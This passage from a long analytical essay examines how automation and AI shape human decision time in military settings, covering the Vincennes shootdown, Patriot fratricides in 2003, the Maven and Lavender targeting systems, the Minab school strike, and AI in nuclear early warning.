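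The senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this, because even a climbing aircraft at that distance could have attacked within the next nine miles. If Crowe was right, correct data might not have saved the flight. Aegis could show that the aircraft was climbing, but it could not identify the type, and Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised it as able to. He also wrote that Aegis "could not lengthen the Captain's decision time", because the ship was so close to the airport.

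These men were judging their own service, and they found no culpable conduct on the ship. A memorandum in another copy of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) shows that Crist did censure someone over the incident, but the defence secretary told him to withdraw the censure. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Fogarty recorded that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight, but this hardly affects his conclusions. The tapes are the inquiry's strongest evidence because they contradict the crew's story. They have one important gap, as nobody could recover what Rogers and his air-warfare officer had called up on their displays.

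The crew's mistakes also shaped what the public first heard. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had at first said the aircraft was diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal corridor. The ship's report after the shooting had given an altitude of 7,800 feet, which one of the air controllers also remembered. Fogarty worked out that the airliner passed through that altitude while falling into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

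Crist ordered a correction to the rule that presumed every aircraft from Iran hostile. Fogarty recommended that the Navy study putting altitude on the large screens and making the transponder reader follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to train against targets that behaved like airliners, and flights to cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet, where a ship's crew would be unlikely to consider them a threat. Of these measures, only the display changes would have helped Rogers use the minutes he had, though the higher flight paths would have removed the need for him to decide.

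### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Telling crews to trust the computer more would have been reasonable after the Vincennes error but poor advice for Patriot crews. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer controlled most of the battle. That made sense in a nuclear war high above the atmosphere, where few friendly aircraft would be in the way, but Patriot operates in crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake a friend for an enemy.

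The Army knew this when it introduced Patriot in 1984, and told crews not to use the automatic mode. It reversed that policy in 1991, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to Hawley, the Army was too pleased with the system after the war to worry about reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. He says he warned of trouble ahead in 1992. Hawley has an interest in this account because the later shootdowns proved him right, but other investigators reached similar conclusions.

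During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the system classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. By Hawley's account, the F/A-18 was classified as the ballistic missile, so the Tornado must have been classified as the anti-radiation missile.

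These labels mattered because they determined which rules applied. Patriot's job in the war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. A crew told that one was coming would believe that it was the target and had only moments to act. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* describes more recent rules that similarly let crews fire quickly at ballistic missiles but are more restrictive about aircraft and cruise missiles. When software misclassifies an aircraft as a missile, it can therefore also remove the checks that protect aircraft.

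The transponder system that should have identified friendly aircraft worked very badly, as it had in many exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix it. Patriot batteries were also poorly connected to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters, so a crew could be "very much alone". The Board's public summary does not give the number of seconds either crew had or identify which of these faults was decisive in each case. The Board reported only that the failures were complex and that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

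The second shooting is more revealing because it happened after the Army had added a safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired, the same compromise as the Vincennes's "hold fire" switch.

Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. At battalion headquarters, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer wanted only to prepare for a possible shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying the F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* lists him among the dead.

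The officer had the authority to decide whether to fire, and may have thought he had not yet made that decision. He had not realised that in automatic mode, readying the launchers meant firing. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley called this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board's criticism had some merit if the screen really did show evidence of a mistake, but the officer would have had to notice it, realise that an order to prepare had launched a missile, and abort, all while the missile was in the air.

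### Why supervision failed

Hawley thinks the Army trusted the system naively, failed to prepare crews to supervise it, and refused to accept that supervising an automatic weapon is a different job from operating one. A crew operating a weapon has to judge each target before firing, while a crew supervising one can go days without judging any and then have to overrule the machine within seconds. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the problem in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

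Training made this worse because, as the Defense Science Board found, the Army had taught operators to trust Patriot's software. Such teaching encourages automation bias, which psychologists have since studied in experiments. Operators also had little to supervise, because automatic mode was close to all or nothing. It had few of what Hawley calls "decision leverage points", where an operator could influence the computer's reasoning. If operators could have told the system to treat a doubtful track as an aircraft until a second radar confirmed it, they would have had a useful third option besides letting Patriot shoot or stopping it altogether.

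More training would help only up to a point, because friendly flights far outnumbered real targets. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which was about one mistake per 20,000 sorties but 18% of its 11 engagements. As with the missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, even a very low error rate was dangerous because real attacks were rare.

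Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the battery's radar in response.

### The case for the automatic mode

Patriot also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, and the Board called the overall result "a substantial success". Any case for removing the automatic mode because of three deaths has to take into account how many people those nine missiles would have killed.

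As an invented example, suppose that a missile that gets through kills five people on average. If requiring approval for every shot had let one missile in five through, it would have caused nine deaths in this war, three times as many as the mistaken shootings did. If it had let one in twenty through, it would have caused about two, slightly fewer than the shootings did. The Board's public summary doesn't estimate how many missiles a slower Patriot would have missed, so the war doesn't show whether requiring approval would have saved lives overall.

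A larger attack strengthens the case for automation, because a crew that can approve one shot in time may be unable to approve ten. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic system. It objected that the Army ran Patriot as if it faced a mass attack, when Iraq fired about one missile every three days at the defended areas, among thousands of friendly flights. Crews could change modes as the threat changes, but this is difficult because a dozen false tracks from radar interference would look like an attack that justifies automatic fire.

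Dividing the work within each engagement would be better. A person could judge whether the track is real, and the computer could then calculate and carry out the interception, which it does better than any crew. The Board recommended something close to this, with more operator control over "major system actions" and new software, displays and training. It also wanted the transponder system repaired and safe corridors set up for returning aircraft. The corridors would prevent some mistakes without taking any of the crew's time.

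After the shootings, Vane asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, and Hawley led the Army's effort to make operators more vigilant. The equipment changed more slowly. The Board expected MEADS, a successor with better connections to other radars, to replace Patriot by about 2015. But CSIS's *Patriot* still describes the older system as the Army's primary air and missile defence, and lists 18 countries that use it. According to Defense.info, the Army is now connecting Patriot to its other missile defences through a common command system, which would address the batteries' isolation in 2003. The same article says AI is expected to help crews tell threats apart and decide faster about aircraft and cruise missiles, the targets for which the rules now require more caution.

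### Boost-phase defence and Golden Dome

Patriot attacks missiles near the end of their flight. Golden Dome, the national missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is also meant to destroy them at the beginning, using interceptors in orbit. In the boost phase, while its rocket motors are burning, a missile is bright and relatively slow, and it has not yet released its warheads or decoys. This phase lasts only about three to five minutes for an intercontinental missile, and an interceptor needs most of that time to reach the missile.

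Suppose a missile's motors burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 40 seconds to detect and track it, and an interceptor flies at 4 kilometres per second. An interceptor launched immediately has 140 seconds to fly and can reach a missile 560 kilometres away. If someone takes 40 seconds to decide, its range falls to 400 kilometres, and it covers only about half the area. The United States would then need roughly twice as many interceptors in orbit to cover the same territory, so the designers would be under great pressure to remove that person from the decision.

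The president could not realistically make this decision. The threat conference that William Odom joined in March 1980 was unusually simple, yet it took five minutes, as long as the boost phase of even a slow missile. Someone would therefore need authority in advance, whether a duty officer with a few seconds to object or, in practice, the people who write the software's firing rules. This predelegation would be less dangerous than Perimeter's, because an interceptor fired on a false warning does not destroy a city.

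Golden Dome would resemble Safeguard more than Patriot, because few friendly aircraft fly where an enemy's missiles take off. But a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a missile in its first minutes of flight. A boost-phase defence would have to fire in less time than the Russian military took to recognise the Norwegian rocket as harmless in 1995. Advance notice of launches would help, but only if it reached the officer or the software that decides whether to fire.

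## AI-assisted targeting in the United States and Israel

Air defence crews have to decide before an incoming missile arrives, but an army on the offensive mostly sets its own deadlines, because it chooses the targets and the day the attack begins. Some targets limit its time, such as a mobile launcher that may drive off within minutes. But a barracks will still be there next week. If an officer has only seconds to review a strike on it, that is usually because the army wants to hit hundreds of other targets on the same day.

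The United States opened its war with Iran in this way on 28 February 2026. In *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, unnamed officials said that the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to finalise targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was a primary school in Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

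### A target's path through Maven

The staff who prepared those strikes used the Maven Smart System, software that the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describe a path that runs roughly as follows:

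1. **Sensor data.** Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 it drew on 179 data sources at Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East.
2. **Detection.** Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
3. **Nomination.** Analysts confirm or reject the label. Staff then filter out unlawful targets and rank the rest.
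4. **Matching.** An algorithm proposes aircraft or missile units for the strike and ranks them, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. **Review and approval.** The request goes up the chain of command inside the software. Lawyers and operational commanders have traditionally examined it at this stage.
6. **Strike.** A user sends the order to the firing unit, then checks the damage on drone or satellite images.

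OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which a program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers at an Army command post to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

Maven gathers information, makes recommendations, and transmits the order, while a person approves each strike. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Maven also uses Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, to summarise documents and answer analysts' questions. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence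 officers but does not directly create targets.

Many fixed targets come from lists that intelligence staff have compiled over years or decades, rather than from the detection step. Maven then helps rank these targets and plan the strikes. The school reached Maven through such a list because an old record still classified its site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

### Speed, staff and volume

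The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September 2026 that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes another official as saying that Maven had 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. Air Force Times cites older Pentagon data, published in 2024, on how often Maven identified objects correctly.

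| Figure | Source | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Stanley, quoted by Harper | Strikes on Iran, 2026 |
| Over 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times the earlier maximum | CSIS | First day of the same war |
| Preparing target lists takes minutes instead of hours | Unnamed officials, Los Angeles Times | Much of the list work before the war |
| About 20 staff do the work of more than 2,000 | Probasco | US exercises compared with the Iraq war |
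| 1,000 targeting decisions an hour | Probasco | An Army goal |
| 60% of objects identified correctly, against 84% for human analysts | Air Force Times | Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier |

The claim that 20 people matched the performance of the best American targeting cell of the Iraq war comes from interviews and from watching the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that developed Maven through its exercises. It does not include a measure of that performance. Exercises also leave out much of what makes targeting hard, such as an enemy who hides among civilians.

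If a 20-person cell had to meet the Army's goal alone, and all 20 people spent all their time making decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Dismissing a target counts as a decision, so meeting the goal would not necessarily mean 1,000 strikes, but 72 seconds leaves little time to find a good reason to dismiss a target.

Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It has probably improved since, and CSIS says its performance has risen dramatically. But the officials' newer figures count users and strikes, and don't measure how many of the 13,000 targets were correctly identified.

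The Pentagon has nevertheless committed itself to Maven. It raised the contract ceiling from $480 million to $1.3 billion in May 2025, when the system had about 20,000 users. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, with its own long-term funding. NATO acquired a version in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

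### How approval can outlast judgement

Suppose one reviewer has to approve or reject every target in an eight-hour shift without a break. The reviewer would have 4.8 minutes for each target if there were 100 nominations, and about 29 seconds if there were 1,000.

The formal procedure is the same in both cases. A person with the authority to refuse opens the file, looks at it and records a decision. A reviewer with 4.8 minutes might compare an old satellite image with a new one and notice a playground, while a reviewer with 29 seconds has time to read the summary and check that the marker is on the right building. Refusing takes longer than agreeing because the reviewer has to find a reason and may have to defend it. A tired reviewer with 600 files left will therefore tend to agree.

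This comparison of some remedies uses invented numbers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. Reviewers catch a fifth of the wrong ones in a 29-second look and four-fifths in a ten-minute check. In a tiered arrangement, they spend a minute on every file and send 100 for a full check, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Targets reviewed in a shift | Time for each | Wrong targets approved |
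|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no limit | 1 | 1,000 | 29 seconds | 40 |
| More reviewers | 21 | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 10 |
| Cap on nominations | 1 | 48 | 10 minutes | Fewer than 1 |
| Tiered review | 5 | 1,000 | 1 minute, plus 10 for the 100 doubtful ones | 26 |

A cap protects the reviewer's time best, but it leaves 952 targets untouched that day. If some of them are missile launchers about to fire, the delay could lead to deaths on the attacker's side. Tiered review costs much less than hiring 21 people, but it relies on a quick look to choose which files get a full check, and a wrong target that looks ordinary will pass without one.

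The volume of targets in the Iran war did not by itself make careful review impossible, because a modern army can afford more reviewers. Giving a full hour to each of the 1,000 targets on the first day would have taken 125 people one eight-hour shift. Finding qualified people is harder than scheduling the hours, since reviewers need to understand imagery, the law and the local area. But the Pentagon once had about 200 people working on preventing civilian harm, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, and it eliminated about 90% of that effort before the war.

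### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known claim about rushed approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. Most public knowledge of the two systems involved comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. He described Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, in November 2023, and Lavender, which recommends people to attack, in April 2024.

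According to Abraham, Lavender used surveillance data to score Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it listed as many as 37,000 suspected militants. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women. The officers also said the army had approved this use of Lavender after checking a sample by hand and finding it about 90% accurate.

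If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would find almost none of them, since it cannot distinguish a militant from a policeman or a man with the same name.

At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could review 1,440 people in an eight-hour shift. But 26 reviewers could have spent ten minutes on each person on the list within a month, and an army of Israel's size could surely have assigned that many. Abraham's sources said that the army often waited to strike until a listed man was at home with his family, so officers could have examined his file at any time before that without hurrying.

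In a statement published by The Guardian, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions in international law and the military's own directives.

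The two accounts contradict each other on what Lavender does, but less so on the review. Requiring an independent examination does not set a minimum time for it, so an officer could formally comply in 20 seconds. The testimony is somewhat credible because the officers were describing conduct of their own that reflects badly on them, but six people are too few to show how typical that conduct was. The software's logs might show this if they record how long each approval took and how many names reviewers rejected, but only the army could publish them.

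Gospel raises the same problem of volume. Aviv Kochavi, who headed the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machine produced 100 a day. He added that the army attacked half of them, which suggests that people or circumstances still filtered the output in 2021 but does not show whether anyone filtered it for civilian harm.

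### What the saved time is for

The military case for automation starts with saving staff time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that people had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Officers moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. If software collects the data, the same staff can spend most of the day on judgement. The software can also show safeguards in the same view as the data, as Maven does by outlining no-strike zones in blue.

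Critics reply that commanders will spend the saved time on more targets. Jack Shanahan, another founding figure of Project Maven, gave a version of this warning in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, telling Albergotti (2026) of a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Russian critics of outsourced command make a similar point about people who can only approve what machines decide.

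Both sides describe something that automation makes possible. The Minab strike is a useful test because reporters have reconstructed it in detail, although most of their sources are unnamed and the Pentagon has not released its investigation.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The school and the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base were a single compound in satellite images from 2013. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database.

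Albergotti's sources blamed people for this and said that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. That is plausible, because software that compares old and new images could have detected the fence, and an internet search would have found the school. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike and could have asked for such a comparison, but nobody has established whether they did.

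His article appeared less than three weeks after the strike, and later reports complicate it. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. Both accounts can be true, because the staff could have skipped a check they wrongly believed Maven was doing, even if Maven made no error. The Army's Patriot crews had trusted their software in a similar way in 2003, though in that case Patriot had misidentified the aircraft.

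CNN's reporting makes the human decision harder to excuse. According to the summary in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), the platform for developing targets carried alerts that the intelligence needed rechecking, but senior commanders set them aside to move quickly. Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian account of the same report, adds that a flagged target needed a senior officer's approval before it could go on the list. This tiered review was sensible, but it failed because the officers who were supposed to stop for doubtful cases were also in a hurry.

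Analysts had also put off updating the records of fixed sites, starting instead with mobile targets and the targets most dangerous to American forces. That order makes sense for protecting pilots and ships, but starting with old records of buildings in towns, where a change of use was most likely, would have protected civilians better.

A specialist might have caught the error, but no member of Centcom's civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one, while Maven was reducing hours of work on target lists to minutes. The staff who were cut could have used the time saved to look for civilians, though the officials were unsure whether such a review would have been enough.

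The commanders who overrode the alerts had the authority to refuse, and the obvious alternative was to leave the site off the target list until someone had checked it. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a real reason to strike many targets at once but a much weaker reason to include a building whose file was years out of date. Reviewers further down the chain had less time and less information, largely because of decisions senior leaders had made, so those leaders were partly responsible for the crisis of command at Minab.

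The time available also matters in law, because it affects which precautions are feasible. A crew under missile attack therefore has a better excuse for omitting precautions than a headquarters that chose its own starting date. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the United States had to take all feasible precautions and clearly did not. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

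Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This supports the claim that software can improve target checks, but the commanders at Minab approved the target despite alerts. More alerts will help only if someone has the time and willingness to delay a strike because of one.

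The Pentagon's report could settle some of these disputes. Officials say it has been nearly complete for months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers intend to withhold it until after the elections. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

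The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, would probably not have prevented the strike on Minab, because it was written for weapons. Under its 2023 version, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. The directive requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls that people can readily understand. A system must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for further instructions.

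A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some from this extra review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

A person using Maven selects the target, so the software does not make a Tomahawk an autonomous weapon under this definition. The directive's loose standard of human judgement still applies, but it sets no minimum review time, no limit on how many targets one person may approve in a shift, and no maximum age for the intelligence. It also does not say whether the reviewer must see the original images. An approval after 29 seconds can satisfy the definition as easily as one after an hour. The law of war and the military's targeting rules also apply to that approval and require more, but they don't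 specify a number of minutes either.

The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 was due in September. If the AI-initiated actions foreseen in the revised targeting doctrine came to include firing weapons, the software would come much closer to the directive's definition of autonomy. For systems that only recommend targets, a useful rule would be to record how long each approval takes and how often reviewers reject a target. If a reviewer approves 1,000 targets in a day and rejects none, a commander should find out whether the quality of the targets explains it.

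### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also try to limit what a military does with its software. According to CSIS, Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had accepted them. While renegotiating a July 2025 contract, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop these restrictions and allow "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results by the time CSIS wrote.

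A software company has to set such a limit in the contract, long before a battle, because no officer under attack will stop to ask it for permission. The Pentagon can reasonably object that a private firm should not decide in advance which lawful weapons a commander may use, especially against a mass missile attack that people are too slow to stop. But if a model chooses targets and fires without approval, people may not have time to correct its mistakes, so a restriction set beforehand may be the only one that works. The two sides disagree about who should write the conditions for predelegation.

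Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because people approved that target. Such a ban does not cover a system in which a person approves every strike, however little time they have to think.

The dispute also showed how much the Pentagon depended on one supplier. Claude was the only large language model in Maven, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that replacing it on classified networks was not as simple as switching on another. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models for those networks. A second supplier protects the Pentagon if a company withdraws its model, but if the software failed during a war, a targeting cell of 20 people still could not keep the same pace by hand.

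## AI in nuclear warning and advice to leaders

No nuclear-armed state has said that it lets AI decide whether to launch its weapons. Governments have instead discussed using AI earlier in the process, to read sensors, keep communications running and prepare the options a leader will see. Any of these uses could give the leader more time, but they could also settle much of the decision before the leader hears about it.

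### What is in use, planned or only proposed

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. He is a retired general who knows how the Pentagon adopts such software, having helped to found Project Maven. But six months earlier General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, had told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Cotton also saw opportunities to move towards adopting it in "the nuclear systems architecture".

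According to Hays (2026) in *On the Precipice*, U.S. Strategic Command has begun exploring AI, but the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put it at the critical points in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) where people make decisions.

The table sorts the public evidence by function. Most of the Russian and Chinese entries come from *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), so they may be out of date.

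| Function | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor analysis | Experiments and development reported | Automated, but AI not confirmed | Early signs of interest |
| Threat assessment | Proposed | Automatic alerts, but AI not confirmed | Early signs of interest |
| Communications | Tools in development for other military networks | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Maintenance | Proposed | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
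| Planning of options | Exploration under way | Announced for the national command centre | Stated interest |
| Advice to a leader | New display and analysis tools planned, AI not specified | Announced for the national command centre | Stated interest, for military commanders |

American work on sensor analysis is the most advanced. Hruby and Miller cite a report that NORAD was helping to build Pathfinder, a program that combines data from military, commercial and government sensors. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile tracks against cluttered backgrounds, and developers hope that AI will better distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight. None of this shows that AI contributes to the warnings NORAD would send a president today.

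The boldest American proposal for threat assessment came from General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, who argued in 2020 that people should be on the loop for missile detection instead of in it, because machines are faster. An alarm would go out unless somebody stopped it. Russia's warning system already sends alerts automatically, but through ordinary automation that does not require machine learning.

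Communications software could find a new route for a message when an attack cuts the usual one. Hruby and Miller think this would calm a crisis, since a government that can repair its links has less reason to treat an attack on them as the start of a nuclear war. Hays warns that the program might reroute traffic in a way that leaves out a key decision-maker. If the link to the defence secretary's aircraft is slow, for example, the program might send the conference call over a faster network that the aircraft can't join. The consultation would then go ahead without the secretary, even though nobody had taken away the secretary's role in it.

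Maintenance is the least controversial use of AI in nuclear warning. Hays puts predicting equipment failures in his lowest risk category, along with training simulators. Such predictions are still worth having, since a faulty circuit probably caused the false alarms of June 1980.

Hays suggests that planners could use AI to model how a crisis might escalate, simulate an adversary's reactions and find options they had missed. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised new technology for "information display and data analysis" to support advice to the president. Hruby and Miller read this as a possible hint at AI, though better display screens without AI would also fit the description.

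Russia has announced that, after an upgrade, AI will assist with decisions at the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow, which handles both nuclear and conventional operations. China has said specifically that it wants AI to help its commanders make decisions, and has displayed systems that combine information for joint operations. Hruby and Miller found too little public information to judge how well the Chinese systems work.

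### Why a warning program is hard to test

A machine-learning program learns from examples. There are plenty of examples of missile launches, because countries test missiles every year and satellites record the heat of the motors, but there are none of a nuclear missile attack. Hruby and Miller add that there is little data on failures of warning systems, or on nuclear-capable hypersonic missiles.

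Engineers therefore have to simulate much of the data. Simulated attacks include only what their designers thought of, so a program that detects all of them has mainly been shown to recognize the kinds of attack those designers imagined.

A clean service record is only limited evidence that a warning program is reliable. Suppose a program sorts 3,703 ambiguous detections, the number of routine missile conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted over 18 months, and never mistakes one for an attack. If an error has not occurred in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. For this program, that limit is 3/3,703, or roughly 1 in 1,200. At about 2,500 detections a year, it could still produce two false alarms a year. The rule gives no limit on the rate of missed attacks, because the program has had no real attacks to detect.

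An unfamiliar event can also produce a confident mistake. Many programs give each possible label a score *s* and convert the scores into probabilities like this:

probability of a label = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

A hypothetical program with three labels gives a detection a score of 4 for "missile", 1 for "satellite launch" and 0 for "natural heat source". The formula converts these scores into a 94% probability of a missile. Then a gas pipeline explodes. The program has no label for pipelines, and its training data included no such event. The fire is much hotter than anything in that data, and the extra heat raises the missile score to 8 and the probability of a missile to 99.9%.

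The percentage measures how highly the program scores "missile" relative to its other labels, and all of the labels may be wrong. An officer who sees 99.9% on a screen would be in much the same position as Petrov, whose computer rated a false alert "highest".

Engineers can add a check that marks an event as unfamiliar when it lies far from the training examples. This would help with the pipeline. But a real attack would also be unfamiliar, since nobody has ever recorded one, so officers could not treat the mark as a sign of a false alarm and would still have to find out what had happened.

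Hruby and Miller warn that people may struggle to notice an error in an AI program's results or to work out an independent answer soon enough. They wanted AI in warning systems to be transparent and continuously tested, but wrote in 2021 that sufficiently transparent systems and the test procedures did not yet exist.

### How software could save minutes for checking

A program can be useful without deciding whether an attack is real. It could put the satellite track, the radar data and recent intelligence on one screen and flag any sensor that seems to be malfunctioning. In June 1980, a program could have reported within a second that the missile counts on the screens matched nothing the sensors had detected.

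Satellite warning leaves about 18 minutes for assessment, conferences and the president's choice, according to American figures. Radar confirms the warning about 10 minutes after the satellites give it. Staff might then need 4 minutes to compare all the data and 2 to brief the president.

| Invented arrangement (minutes) | Waiting for radar | Comparing data | Briefing | Left for the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
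| People compare the data | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Software compares the data | 10 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Software compares the data, nobody waits for radar | 0 | 1 | 2 | 15 |

Faster software gives the president 3 more minutes, enough for someone to telephone a radar station or ask whether Moscow has announced a test. The software cannot make the missile visible to radar any sooner. Dropping the radar check would save by far the most time and leave the president plenty of time to think, but without radar confirmation the warning may well be false.

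Hruby and Miller describe a compromise in which the alert could go out at once if a satellite detected a launch from a site where analysts had already seen preparations. The radar data would follow while the leaders were conferring. In the example, the president would start thinking after 3 minutes and learn what the radar had found before the order was due. This is a sensible use of the time if the president waits for the radar data. But no machine or official can make an American president wait, and preparations that begin with the first alert may look threatening to the other side.

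### The dispute over decision time

Hruby and Miller conclude that, with today's sensors, AI in early warning is probably stabilising if governments manage the risks. They estimate that an intercontinental missile attack leaves about 15 minutes to decide, and argue that a crisis is safer if countries that might launch before impact have longer. AI could combine data faster and tell missiles from decoys or harmless objects. Software can also watch continuously without tiring. They add that faster warning isn't necessarily the best way to gain time.

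Hays wants modernisation to put resilience ahead of speed. He fears that automation will bypass the sensors needed to confirm a warning and leave people too little time to deliberate. He compares this with the pressure aboard the Vincennes. He notes that some delays in nuclear command are intentional, such as those caused by the locks on warheads, which allow a person to intervene. A program designed to remove delay could treat such a safeguard as a fault.

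Shanahan accepts that AI might improve early warning, but thinks the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing the human role in them, probably outweigh the benefits. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, argued in June 2025 that an opaque recommendation from decision-support software can bias a leader towards acting.

Uncertainty can be lost as information moves up the chain of command. Suppose one program identifies a vehicle as a missile launcher, a second infers that it is preparing to fire, and a third predicts that the enemy will attack. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. But each program may process the previous answer as certain, and the leader may see only the final prediction with "90%" beside it. Shanahan calls such compounding errors cascading effects and fears they would be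 worst when several models use one another's outputs without enough supervision.

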